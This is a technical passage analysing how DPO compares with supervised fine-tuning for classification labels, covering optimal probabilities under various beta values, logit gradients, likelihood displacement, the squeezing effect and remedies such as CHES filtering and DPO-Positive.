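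Now suppose that the label is uncertain. Among items that the model can't tell apart, a share $p$ has the gold label A and the rest have B. A share $p$ of the pairs then prefers A to B, and the others prefer B to A. As with human preferences, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$, which gives the optimal log-odds

$$\operatorname{logit}(q^*) = \operatorname{logit}(q_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

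The table shows the result when 90% of such items have the label A.

| Beta | Optimal $q$, reference at 0.5 | Optimal $q$, reference at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The optimal probability under cross-entropy is 0.9 in every row. If the reference model gives both labels equal probability, DPO has the same optimum only when beta is 1. At the common setting of 0.1, DPO's optimal odds are about 3.5 billion to 1, even though one item in ten has the other label.

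The right-hand column is closer to normal practice, because DPO usually starts from an SFT model. If SFT has fitted the data perfectly, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9. DPO on the same labels then counts the same evidence a second time and raises the probability above 0.9 at any finite beta. Theory therefore predicts overconfidence even when the reference model is well calibrated, and more of it at a lower beta.

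Accuracy doesn't change in any of these cases, since A remains the more probable label. It can change when the reference model disagrees with the data. Suppose A is correct for 60% of the items but the reference model assigns A a probability of only 0.2. With beta at 1, the optimal probability of A is 0.27, so the model still answers B. With beta at 0.1, it is 0.94, and the model answers A. The switch happens at a beta of about 0.29. A low beta lets the data outweigh a biased reference model, but it also pushes the probability of A far above 0.6, the value that cross-entropy training would reach from any starting point.

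### More than two labels

With $K$ labels, the result depends on how the rejected label is selected. The simplest method draws it uniformly from the $K-1$ wrong labels. Let $p_k$ be the share of indistinguishable items with gold label $k$. The pair with $i$ chosen and $j$ rejected then occurs with probability $p_i/(K-1)$, and the reverse pair with probability $p_j/(K-1)$. Among all comparisons between these two labels, the share that $i$ wins is

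$$\frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log p_k$ as the reward of label $k$. The formula for the best policy then gives

$$\pi^*(k) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\, p_k^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the three labels of natural language inference have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each label equal probability. With beta at 1, the optimal policy's probabilities equal these shares. Raising beta to 2 flattens the probabilities to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, while lowering it to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

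Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a similar formula for responses in general. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses in the dataset and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Their proof assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. Label pairs violate this because the rejected label always differs from the chosen one. In the two-label task with $p$ at 0.9, beta at 1 and a reference model that gives both labels equal probability, their formula gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988, while the correct optimum is 0.9. The formula doubles the log-odds that the data add.

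Selecting the hardest wrong label as the rejected response causes a more serious problem. Mahajan and Rangaswamy, for example, rejected whichever wrong class their SFT model found most probable. Suppose the shares are again 0.7 for entailment, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction, and the SFT model ranks the labels in this order. Items labelled entailment then reject neutral, while items labelled neutral or contradiction reject entailment. Contradiction is sometimes chosen but never rejected, so it is preferred in every comparison with entailment. The loss keeps falling as the odds of contradiction over entailment grow, and the optimum puts all the probability on contradiction, the rarest label.

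A normal training run would stop long before that point. In the first step, the average upward push on entailment is four times the push on contradiction. Reselecting the hardest label as the model changes would probably prevent the problem too, because contradiction would become the rejected label once it was the most probable wrong answer. But a set of hard pairs fixed in advance doesn't have the optimum the formula describes.

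The formula is also informative only for groups of items that the model treats alike. If the model can tell an item apart from the others, that item has a single gold label, so the preference is certain and there is no finite optimum.

### What each loss does to the logits

For a one-token label, the two losses can also be compared step by step. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) write the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits as the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. A training step therefore raises the correct token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

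In DPO, the softmax denominator cancels between the chosen and rejected labels, leaving only the difference between their logits. A gradient step raises the chosen logit by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ times the learning rate, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. The table shows both directions for the soccer item, whose correct label is entailment, with DPO at its first step and $\beta = 1$.

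| Label | Probability | SFT | DPO, neutral rejected | DPO, contradiction rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 0.705 | +0.295 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| neutral | 0.259 | −0.259 | −0.5 | 0 |
| contradiction | 0.035 | −0.035 | 0 | −0.5 |

SFT pushes neutral down without a rejected label. It also pushes neutral down more than seven times as hard as contradiction, because the model assigns neutral a higher probability. DPO with randomly drawn rejected labels would push both down equally.

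DPO is even closer to SFT if the model supplies the rejected label. Suppose DPO draws wrong labels in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so that neutral is the rejected label 88% of the time. The average first step is then +0.5 for entailment, −0.44 for neutral and −0.06 for contradiction, which is 1.7 times the SFT column. For a single-token answer, an SFT step therefore has the same direction as the average DPO step against the model's own errors.

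Pan and colleagues prove a related result for whole responses. They keep the chosen responses fixed and sample the rejected ones from the model as it trains. For small beta, the gradient is approximately that of SFT on the chosen responses, plus a small KL penalty. The rejected responses have almost no effect on average, because the gradients of a model's log-probabilities average to zero over its own samples. They tested this on two datasets with an 8-billion-parameter model. On UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with several scored responses each, online DPO reached 62.0% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and 79.7% on school mathematics problems, while continued SFT reached 61.6% and 79.5%.

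However, the two methods differ in step size. SFT scales each item's push by the probability that the model still gives to other answers, so if the correct label already has a probability of 0.99, the push on its logit is only 0.01. The DPO push depends on the change since the start of training, so it starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair, whether the reference model was right or wrong. SFT therefore concentrates more on the model's mistakes at first than DPO does.

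In DPO, the chosen term lowers each of the other logits in proportion to its class's probability, as SFT does, and the rejected term raises it by the same amount, so these logits do not change. Luo and colleagues studied the rejected term by itself. They trained a small three-class model towards class 0 and then away from class 1, and classes 1 and 2 both lost probability to class 0. This is the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of one answer moves probability to whichever answer the model already favoured.

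Even with both halves present, the probability of a third label can change, because all probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the chosen label has probability 0.1, the rejected label 0.6 and a third label, also wrong, 0.3. One DPO step of the size in the table raises the chosen label to 0.20 but also raises the third label to 0.36. The SFT step would lower the third label slightly, to 0.28. When the model already prefers the chosen label to the rejected one, DPO also lowers the third label's probability.

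If every logit could move independently, a DPO step would always make the chosen label more probable, but in a real network the logits share parameters. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. A language model turns the prompt into a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of that vector and the token's own vector, its unembedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a component in that direction.

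As an invented example, let the chosen token have the vector (1, 0), the rejected token (2, 1) and a third token (−1, 0). If only the hidden embedding moves, it moves along (−1, −1), and the three logits change by −1, −3 and +1. The margin between the chosen and rejected tokens grows by 2, as the loss requires, but the chosen token's logit falls and an unrelated token's rises. Training also updates the token vectors, which helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token does worse the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected token's, and they observed its probability fall in experiments with one-token answers. Labels of several tokens add terms that depend on the hidden embeddings at each position. A small enough SFT step on one example can't lower the probability of the correct response, because the SFT loss directly measures that probability.

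### Probability outside the pair

The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with three possible responses and one preference pair.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Response not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
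| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The policy with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss reaches zero once the rejected response has no probability, however little the chosen one has. Here the probability of the correct response has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, while that of a response absent from the comparisons has risen to 0.8. With beta at 1, their implicit rewards are −0.41 and 0.47, respectively. This policy would solve the reinforcement learning problem if the unseen response really were better, and the dataset contains no comparison to rule that out.

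Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier version of the example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* It ends with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. Their reference model gives the third response zero probability, so the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning would exclude this solution. They also ran a small experiment that resembles a classification task, with eight prompts, eight possible responses and one best response for each prompt. The preference data covered only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of some responses outside the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO with the KL penalty learned the best policy.

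Pan and colleagues, however, offer a proof that a DPO step leaves the probability of a response outside the data unchanged. When logits are independent, the step leaves the response's logit unchanged but can still change its probability, as the example with the third label showed. They also conclude that DPO has no signal for raising the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. The counterexamples are consistent with this, because the loss doesn't distinguish good unseen responses from bad ones.

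How much this matters for labels depends on how the model gives its answer. If an evaluation compares only the probabilities of two permitted labels, their ratio determines the answer, and no other response can be chosen. If the model writes freely, the missing probability may go to a differently formatted label or to the start of an explanation. With three or more labels, it can also go to a wrong label that the pair didn't include.

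When labels have several tokens, DPO can also move probability to responses that are neither label. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a model that ignores word order and gives each token a single score. In this model, DPO moves probability away from the chosen response and towards sequences that contain only the tokens that best separate it from the rejected one. If "very good" is the chosen label and "very bad" the rejected one, "good good" gains the most. A real language model takes word order into account, but the shared word "very" still cancels from the margin, so the loss does nothing to keep it probable.

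### DPO as a classification problem

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, trace the underspecification to an implicit classifier in the DPO loss. Its two classes are "chosen" and "rejected", regardless of the task's own classes, and it computes their probabilities by applying softmax to the implicit rewards. Cross-entropy with a target of 100% for the chosen response gives the DPO loss. IPO, which has a finite target margin, corresponds to a target of about 62% and a squared error on the log-odds. Cross-entropy with a target of $1-\varepsilon$ gives conservative DPO, whose optimal margin is also finite, at $\operatorname{logit}(1-\varepsilon)/\beta$.

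A softer target therefore limits the margin but still leaves one equation for two unknown probabilities. In the example that Asadi and colleagues give, $\varepsilon$ is 1/11, beta is 1, and the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one. Any solution must make the chosen response 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which would give a ratio of 5.)

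Their method, which they later renamed C2-DPO, adds a second equation. For some monotonic function $\varphi$,

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l)) = \varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l))$$

The right-hand side is constant, so the two probabilities can't both fall. Asadi and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the chosen response is more probable than under the reference model and the rejected one is less probable. They try two choices of $\varphi$. The identity keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant, which in the example gives 0.029 for the chosen response and 0.0014 for the rejected one. The logarithm keeps their product constant and gives 0.063 and 0.0032. During training, they add the squared violation of the constraint to the loss with a small weight.

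For labels, the identity constraint is the more natural choice because it prevents probability from leaving the two labels. The logarithmic constraint, if strictly enforced, would fix the product of the two probabilities. If the two labels hold all the probability, at 0.9 and 0.1, the correct label could then never rise above 0.9, because that would lower the product. But with the weight of 0.0002 that Asadi and colleagues used, the penalty for moving to 0.99 and 0.01 is only about 0.001, so the constraint would hardly matter in practice.

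Their experiments used open-ended instructions and Reddit summaries, where the logarithmic version worked better. Their best models also usually gave more probability to some answers that weren't in the data. In open-ended writing, an unseen answer can be better than the chosen one, but no label in a closed list is better than the correct one.

Another way to fix both probabilities is to judge each response separately. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) train a classifier that maps chosen responses to 1 and rejected ones to 0, with the implicit reward as its logit. They prove that the classifier's cross-entropy exceeds the DPO loss on the same pair, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. If the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses fall from 1 and −1 to −1 and −3, the DPO loss stays at 0.127.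 The classifier's loss rises from 0.63 to 1.36, so it penalises a fall in the chosen response's reward. In tests on open-ended preference data, though, this version did worse than DPO until Jung and colleagues subtracted a running average of the rewards. That subtraction weakens the penalty, because the average falls when both rewards fall.

### Which half of the pair matters more

If the rejected response mattered as much as the chosen one, its quality should affect the trained model about as much as the chosen response's quality does. Pan and colleagues tested this by collecting five responses to each prompt, ranking them with a reward model, and training on different combinations. These are some of their results on UltraFeedback, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for length.

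| Chosen / rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
| Best / second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 79.0 |
| Second worst / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, replacing the best chosen response with a poor one lowered the score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with a good one lowered it by 2.9. In another comparison, which kept the chosen responses the same, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

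Their evidence is weaker for questions with a definite answer. The same two replacements lowered the MMLU score by 3.4 and 2.3 points, and on school mathematics the rejected response made slightly more difference than the chosen one. These differences are small, and the training pairs weren't labels. Even so, the conclusion matters for classification. Better chosen responses were the main source of improvement in this study, and they aren't available when the chosen response is already the gold label.

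### The case for DPO and what a rejected label adds

Supporters of DPO argue that SFT never shows the model a mistake. Yin and colleagues write that training only on correct examples limits a model's ability to learn which of two answers is better. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes SFT as teaching the model "what to do" and many preference methods as also teaching it "what not to do". Unlike SFT, DPO also has an explicit reference model, so it should preserve more of what the model could already do. It may also overfit less, because it rewards relative improvement rather than exact reproduction of a target text.

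The argument that DPO benefits from seeing mistakes is weak when the responses are only labels. In a two-label task, the gold label determines the wrong one, so the rejected label adds no information. With more labels, a rejected label chosen at random adds only noise, and one sampled from the model reflects the model's own probabilities, which SFT already uses. But a rejected label adds information if someone chooses it for a reason that the gold label doesn't reveal. For example, a hospital might consider one misdiagnosis much more dangerous than another and include more pairs that reject the dangerous one.

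The reference model can still limit how far the relative probabilities of the two labels in a pair change, but with gold labels, how much it does so depends on when training stops. DPO also leaves the relative probabilities of tokens outside the pair unchanged if the logits are independent.

Theory doesn't support the expectation that DPO will overfit less than SFT at the usual settings. Azar and colleagues' argument about deterministic preferences suggests that it will overfit more, and SFT has no long text to memorise when the label is a single token. Cross-entropy also has no finite optimum when the label is certain. But with two labels and a reference model that gives them equal probability, its gradient equals that of DPO with beta at 1, which shrinks much faster than the gradient at 0.1 as the model learns an item. DPO with beta at 0.1 therefore gives more relative weight than SFT to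 items the model has already learned.

Yin and colleagues expect SFT to suffice where an objectively correct answer exists, and DPO to help where there may be undiscovered answers better than the chosen one. They report that six code-generation tasks support this. SFT was more stable for correctness, security and removing poor coding patterns, while SFT followed by DPO worked best for efficiency, complexity and conciseness. Classification with gold labels belongs with the first three tasks because it has objectively correct answers, although labels are far shorter than programs.

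A rejected chain of reasoning can carry more information than a rejected label, because the correct answer doesn't determine what the rejected chain contains. In the soccer example, SFT on the chosen reasoning makes "The males could" less probable as an opening, but it never trains the model on what comes after those words. The rejected response contains that continuation, including the claim that the premise doesn't settle the question. If the model wrote the rejected response, it also shows a specific error the model makes, out of an enormous number of possible wrong arguments.

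The label doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, so DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including its true observation that males may be boys. Whether the extra information outweighs this noise depends on how often a wrong label comes from faulty reasoning, which we can't determine from the formulas.

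## Experiments in which the correct answer loses probability

Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one 0.4, and DPO changes these to 0.1 and 0.05. The odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rise from 1:2 to 2:1, so the margin is 1.386. With beta at 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.223. But the correct answer has lost half its probability, and responses outside the preference pair now have a total probability of 0.85. The SFT loss on the correct answer would have risen from 1.61 to 2.30.

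Razin and colleagues gave the name likelihood displacement to cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower after training than before, even though the loss has fallen. The zero-loss policy with three responses in the previous section showed that the DPO loss permits this. It is common in practice, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that describe it.

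*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses over a very long run, using GPT-2 Medium and 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The average for chosen responses was −247.2 at the first epoch, −280.5 at epoch 100 and −308.3 at epoch 1,000. The average for rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap kept widening. More than half of the fall for chosen responses had happened by epoch 100, although few people would train for 1,000 epochs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average probability of chosen responses also fell on test data, so the effect is not confined to memorised pairs.

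### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier papers had blamed displacement on small models, large datasets, long responses or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested the first three together by training models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers. They then repeated the experiment without the SFT stage. Their prompts asked the model whether it would say a statement from the Persona dataset, with answers such as Yes, No, Sure or Never.

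They first ran one epoch of SFT on 1,000 prompts about statements for or against the view that the ends justify the means. For statements in favour, the SFT label was a random choice from No, Never, Maybe and Perhaps. For statements against, it was a random choice from Yes, Yeah, Sure, Certainly and Absolutely. They then ran 100 steps of DPO with beta at 0.1 on one randomly selected prompt with one preference pair. They repeated this for ten prompts per setting and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step, which left at least five runs per setting.

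In the table, a raised dot marks a leading space, which makes a different token. The third column shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The last column shows the main gains from the start of DPO to step 100.

| Model | Chosen / rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Main gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | ·Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18 |
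| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | ·No +0.44, ·no +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.71, ·Yes +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | ·yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.86 |

The correct answer's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. A large drop can therefore occur with an 8-billion-parameter model, one prompt and one-token answers. The probability still fell by 0.10 to 0.99 when the SFT stage was skipped, and by 0.01 to 0.87 with IPO, which has a finite target margin.

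When the rejected token was close in meaning to the chosen one, probability sometimes moved to words with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose in all eight remaining runs, by an average of 0.40 within five steps. Razin and colleagues call such a shift catastrophic, and call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one.

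These results look less alarming in the last column of the table, which shows that in four of the six settings the chosen token was still more probable at step 100 than before DPO. Its probability had risen steeply and then fallen partway back, which isn't displacement under the start-to-end definition. The swing to "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also temporary, and by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space. In the other two models, tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability in only one or two runs each.

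The three Yes/No settings are the closest to ordinary classification, because the two answers have opposite meanings. In these settings, the notable gains in probability all went to other spellings of "yes". Llama-3-8B would have written "yes" instead of "Yes", which matters only if the scoring program is case-sensitive.

### Why a word of opposite meaning can gain

Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embedding and the token vectors, whose inner products are the logits, as directly trainable and follow them through very small training steps. For one prompt with one-token answers, they prove that the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes at a rate proportional to

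$$\langle w_z,\; w_{\text{chosen}} - w_{\text{rejected}} \rangle + c$$

where $w$ is a token's vector and $c$ is the same for every such $z$. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose vectors point in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. If the chosen and rejected words are similar, most of their shared meaning cancels in that difference.

For instance, suppose each word's vector has a single coordinate that measures how affirmative the word is, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. The difference between No and Never is +1, so the hidden embedding moves in the affirmative direction. The logits of Yes, No and Never then change by +1, −1 and −2. This widens the margin between No and Never, which lowers the loss, but only the logit of Yes rises.

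Token vectors in real models have thousands of coordinates, so Razin and colleagues separated the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for every model and pair they tested, and it can raise the probability of tokens unrelated to the chosen one.

This account depends on the hidden embedding moving. Razin and colleagues also prove that if only the output layer is trainable, so that the embedding stays fixed and only the token vectors change, training on a single pair can't lower the chosen token's probability.

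A labelled dataset has many items that share a few labels, and their theory covers that case too. Let $y_w$ be the chosen label for item $x$, and let another item prefer $y'_w$ to $y'_l$. The other item's effect on the log-probability of $y_w$ for $x$ is proportional to the inner product of the two items' hidden embeddings times

$$\mathbb{1}[y_w = y'_w] - \mathbb{1}[y_w = y'_l] + \pi(y'_l \mid x) - \pi(y'_w \mid x)$$

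where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The inner products were all positive on the Persona prompts.

The soccer item has probabilities of 0.705 for entailment, 0.259 for neutral and 0.035 for contradiction. A second item that prefers entailment to neutral has a factor of +0.55, and one that prefers neutral to entailment has a factor of −0.55. An item that prefers neutral to contradiction has a factor of −0.22, so it lowers the soccer item's probability of entailment even though its own pair doesn't include entailment. Cross-entropy training causes similar interference between items, so this part of the effect isn't specific to DPO.

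These results suggest caution with label words that are close in meaning, such as "false" and "mostly false" in a fact-checking task or "unlikely" and "very unlikely" in a medical one. Selecting the hardest wrong label as the rejected response makes such pairs more common, because a model tends to confuse neighbouring grades. By analogy with No and Never, training a model to prefer "mostly false" to "false" could raise the probability of "true". This is a prediction, since none of the experiments here tested graded labels.

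Replacing the label words with digits or letters doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the theory depends on the tokens' vectors, not on their meaning in the task. With any open model, a developer can compute before training which tokens' vectors align best with the difference between the two labels' vectors, and change the labels if a wrong answer ranks high.

### The CHES score and a test of filtering

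For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the two responses are to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

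A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The exact theory multiplies each inner product by a coefficient that depends on the model's token probabilities. The score sets all these coefficients to one because about 69% of them were positive in practice.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, another instruction dataset. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO separately on each set. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores exactly matched the order of the falls in the chosen responses' probability for every model. In the lowest-scoring sets, the chosen responses gained probability. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance and the inner product of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls.

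The score can't rank label-only pairs when each label is a single token. The model predicts both labels from the same hidden embedding, so $H_w$ equals $H_l$ and the score is zero for every pair. Only the token vectors can then distinguish risky pairs from safe ones.

Length strongly influences the score for reasoned answers. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive. In the extreme case where all hidden embeddings are identical, the score is proportional to $T_w(T_l - T_w)$, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so it is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. A dataset that contrasts short correct solutions with long, confused wrong ones would score high.

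The filtering test used a length-corrected version of the score. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and when both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

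After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs, raised the refusal rates instead, but the rates still fell when more than 15% of the pairs were kept. Adding an NLL term also prevented the drop, but filtering to the lowest-scoring 5% led to higher rates.

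Refusing or complying is a two-class verdict, and in most of the high-scoring pairs both responses had the same verdict. Pairs that contrast a correct label with a wrong one always differ in verdict, so they are not the type that did the most harm here. Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled responses, always pairing a chosen refusal with a rejected non-refusal, and the chosen responses gained probability. However, they used a fifth of the learning rate they had used for the original pairs, which may explain part of the gain.

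### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, had already linked displacement to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, which they measured by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. According to Razin and colleagues, they showed in controlled settings that training on pairs with a small edit distance can make the chosen response lose probability.

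Suppose two worked solutions differ in one number and continue with the same words. The tokens before that number cancel from the margin because both responses share them and their contexts. After the number, DPO pushes up the probability of each word in the correct solution and pushes down the probability of the same word in the wrong one, in almost the same context. If a word has a probability of 0.95 after the correct number and 0.7 after the wrong one, the upward push on its logit is proportional to 0.05 and the downward push to 0.3. If the two contexts have similar hidden embeddings, the larger downward push also affects the correct solution, and the word loses probability there too.

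This problem would affect a pair with an error in the middle of the reasoning. A pair that differs only in the final label doesn't have it, because no shared words follow the label, unless the two labels end in the same tokens.

In Razin and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, edit distance was a poor predictor of which preference pairs would cause the preferred answer to lose probability. This doesn't contradict *Smaug*, whose result concerns pairs that differ in only a few tokens, because two open-ended answers to an instruction rarely differ by so little.

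The remedy that Pal and colleagues proposed, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[m - \lambda \max\big(0, -\ell(y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\ell(y_w)$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. In the opening example, the log-ratio is −0.693 and the margin is 1.386. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty cancels the margin and the loss stays at 0.693, its value before the change. With $\lambda = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, the loss rises to 2.20. If the chosen response is at or above its reference probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

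### How lowering an unlikely response feeds the most likely one

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examined the downward push on the rejected response as a possible cause. Suppose four labels have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and the second is correct. A step that only pushes down the fourth label raises each of the other logits in proportion to its label's probability. With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become 0.82, 0.14, 0.03 and 0.01. The first label gains 0.12, of which only 0.04 comes from the fourth label. The other 0.08 comes from the third label and the correct label.

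This is the squeezing effect, described in the previous section for a three-class model. Ren and Sutherland prove for logistic regression that the probability of the rejected label always falls and the probability of the most likely remaining label always rises. The other labels usually lose more probability when the distribution is sharply peaked or the rejected label was already unlikely.

They then trained six language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from Anthropic's dialogue data or from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and several unrelated texts. The chosen response's probability rose steadily during SFT, but none of the tracked responses gained probability during DPO.

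To find where the lost probability had gone, they took the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities of those tokens. The sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs of DPO, whereas the log-probability of the chosen response had risen only from −130 to −90 in SFT. DPO was concentrating probability on the tokens that were already most probable, whether or not they were right. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found the same concentration with one of these models, and found that responses that were already improbable lost a disproportionate amount of probability.

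Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone can't explain displacement. In the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse mathematically, the upward push on the chosen response always outweighs the squeezing. The example with four labels is consistent with this. If the same step also pushes up the second label, the probabilities become 0.53, 0.41, 0.04 and 0.01, so the correct label's probability has doubled.

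Both accounts can hold for different kinds of answer. With one-token labels, the loss pushes the chosen label up and the rejected label down at the same position, and the chosen label can lose probability only through shared parameters. When the answers include reasoning, the two texts diverge after a few words. The loss then pushes down rejected tokens in contexts that don't occur in the chosen response, without pushing any other token up there, and the effects can spread to other contexts through the shared parameters.

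The squeezing effect is worst when the rejected response is already improbable, as wrong labels drawn at random often are. Responses sampled from the model itself are more probable, and Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason why such data usually work better.

They propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained the usual way, with a win rate of 47%. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the new model's answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude 3 in 60%.

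The remedy of running SFT on both responses before DPO assumes that the rejected response is often reasonable too, but a wrong label is not. In a two-label task, this SFT stage would train the model to give each label a probability of 0.5. DPO with beta at 1 would then be the same as cross-entropy, as the previous section showed, so the extra stage would only erase what the model had already learned about the task.

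### Later accounts of where the probability goes

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived a condition that covers responses of any length. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After one small DPO step, the change in the chosen response's probability has the same sign as

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

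The chosen response loses probability when its gradient points in a similar direction to the rejected response's gradient and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently larger. SFT on the chosen responses makes the model more confident in them, which tends to make their gradients small. This is consistent with Ren and Sutherland's observation that the probability drop is worse after a longer SFT stage.

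Jian and colleagues also state a theorem that when the chosen response's probability falls, the lost probability goes mainly to the most probable output. This is not true in general. A counterexample adds the word Nope at −1.5 to the one-coordinate example, with probabilities of 0.4 for Nope, 0.3 for Yes, 0.2 for No and 0.1 for Never. If a small step moves only the hidden embedding, No and Nope both lose probability and Yes gains it, even though Nope was the most probable word, because alignment between token vectors can outweigh the advantage of being most probable.

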